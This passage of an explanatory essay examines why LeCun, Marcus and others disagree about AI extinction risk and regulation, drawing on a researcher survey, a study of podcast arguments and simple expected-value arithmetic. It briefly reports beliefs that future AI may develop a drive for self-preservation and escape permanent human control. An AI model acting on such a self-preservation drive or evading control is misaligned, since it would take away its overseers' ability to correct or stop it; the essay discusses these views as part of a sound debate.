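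The respondents fell into two loose camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that people can always turn it off and that its risks are overstated. The other saw future AI as an agent that people might not control, and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation. The five most strongly linked beliefs were all about control and danger, and didn't include the belief that current methods can produce AGI. But the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about was closely linked to the others, so doubts about timing and doubts about danger often went together.

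Field suggests that some skepticism about risk comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better, and those who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. It may also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Unfamiliarity can't explain LeCun's skepticism, since he debated the idea at length with Russell in 2019.

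The sample is also weak. About 90% of the people Field contacted didn't reply, and those who did may have had stronger views. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program. Their average scores exactly fit a group of seven people, so the striking differences between them and everyone else rest on very few answers.

In a newer study, *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises and conclusions. A version revised in September 2026 compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The two agreed about the current state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about how fast abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

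Much of LeCun's case in that interview was about recovery. He expected everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter does. He also thought breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy answered, in effect, that an existential failure leaves no chance to try again. Ada and Ben agreed about recovery only to keep the arithmetic simple, and LeCun would probably put his own figure well below 30%.

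The study covers one podcast, whose guests are not typical of researchers. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to fill in at least one unstated premise. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Even so, Koçak and colleagues found much the same thing as the forecasters' study, that people on opposite sides of the extinction debate mostly differ over predictions and causes. Differences in values played a larger part in the debate over AI companions.

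### Why they want different laws

Estimates of danger don't settle what the law should be. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If p is the chance of the catastrophe, the expected benefit is

0.1 × p × $1 trillion = p × $100 billion,

so the rule is worth its cost when p is above 1%. Before the breakthroughs, neither Ada nor Ben should want it. Afterward Ada should, at 8.1%, and Ben still shouldn't, at 0.135%. But if the rule cost only $100 million, Ben should want it too. LeCun could oppose a rule because he thinks the danger is small or because he thinks the rule would do great damage, and his answers usually contain both reasons.

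Some of the skeptical forecasters were surprisingly open to regulation. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying deserved the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". So something besides the size of the risk must help explain why Marcus and LeCun disagree. The table lists five possible explanations and a test for each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
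|---|---|
| Burden of proof | LeCun opposes rules on research even when they cost open developers nothing |
| Trust in government | LeCun accepts rules from an independent scientific body that he would reject from a state |
| Fear of concentrated power | LeCun accepts strict rules that apply only to the largest closed laboratories |
| Professional background | People with the same training mostly agree about policy |
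| Financial interest | Either man changes his position soon after his interests change |

The forecasters' study shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside something smarter than they are.

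One participant pointed out that two people who reason the same way can disagree about whether disaster is more likely than not, depending on which outcome they break into steps. A skeptic lists the steps that disaster requires and multiplies their probabilities. If there are four and each has an 80% chance, the chance of disaster is about 41%. A concerned person lists the steps that survival requires. With the same four 80% chances, the chance of survival is about 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of disaster.

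Marcus and LeCun disagree about who bears the burden of proof when an AI system is released. Marcus wants the company to show that its product is safe, while LeCun asked critics of Galactica and of open models to show that someone had been harmed. But neither applies one rule everywhere. LeCun accepts that a company should have to test software that reads medical images, and Marcus puts the burden on people who predict extinction when he asks them to explain how every human would die. The burden of proof therefore explains their quarrel over general-purpose chatbots better than it explains their views as a whole.

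Marcus and LeCun differ little in their distrust of AI companies. LeCun has called Elon Musk's xAI a "failure" and warned that AI laboratories face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise their prices, according to Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. They differ more over governments. Marcus expects a well-designed agency to restrain the companies, while LeCun expects the companies to use it against their rivals. Three years of inaction in Congress give Marcus little reason for hope, but they don't show that an agency would fail if it existed.

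Fear of concentrated power fits most of LeCun's record. He objects most strongly to rules that would make open models harder to publish, as SB 1047 might have done, and he is relaxed about rules on specific products. His response to the slowdown proposals of autumn 2026 is harder to explain this way. Someone who mainly feared concentration might welcome a pause that applied only to the largest closed laboratories, but LeCun has rejected the whole idea of slowing down. He may assume that any such rule would soon spread to open developers, which is plausible, but he could clarify his position by saying whether he would accept a pause that didn't.

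Professional background seems to explain little. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are among the best-known people warning of catastrophe. In Field's survey, industry and academic respondents gave similar answers when asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 and 3.27 on a five-point scale, though only about 14 respondents worked in industry. Marcus's training in psychology may help explain why he notices errors and what people do with them, but it doesn't explain why he wants an agency modeled on the FDA, since Jordan also studies AI's effects on people and is much less alarmed.

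LeCun has also had financial interests in these questions, first through Meta and now through AMI Labs. Constantin notes that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own company while warning of a bubble. Investors in AMI Labs are betting that LLMs will fall short and that a different design will be both smarter and safer, so LeCun now has a stake in his claims about capabilities as well as his claims about risk.

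Marcus has interests too, though the known ones are smaller. Besides his two former companies, he has books and a newsletter whose readers expect criticism of the industry. He has also proposed that companies pay for the works they train on, which would benefit him as an author. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 a book to settle a copyright case, which suggests his direct gain would be modest. He probably benefits more from the attention he gets for criticizing AI.

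A financial interest explains little if a person would have held the same view without it. LeCun criticized LLMs in 2022, while he worked for a company that was building them, and he still defended open models after he left. Marcus made his main argument about neural networks in 1998, long before he had a company or a newsletter. Both men held their beliefs before they had money to gain from them, which counts against the simplest version of the charge, that money produced the beliefs. Income could still make it harder for a person to abandon a view that the evidence has weakened.

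Marcus showed in September how to keep motives and arguments apart. Although he thought Coxon was exaggerating, he began his reply by defending Coxon against people who had lied about his time at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He then separated the claims Coxon could make as an insider from those that were speculation. Readers can sort LeCun's claims the same way. His experience gives weight to his account of how hard it is to build a world model, but his prediction that regulators will serve Anthropic's interests needs as much evidence as anyone else's would.

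LeCun's motives may be easier to judge once AMI Labs has a product. Financial interest will look like a much stronger explanation than it does now if the company sells a closed model and he stops arguing for openness, and a weaker one if he supports rules that would cost the company money.
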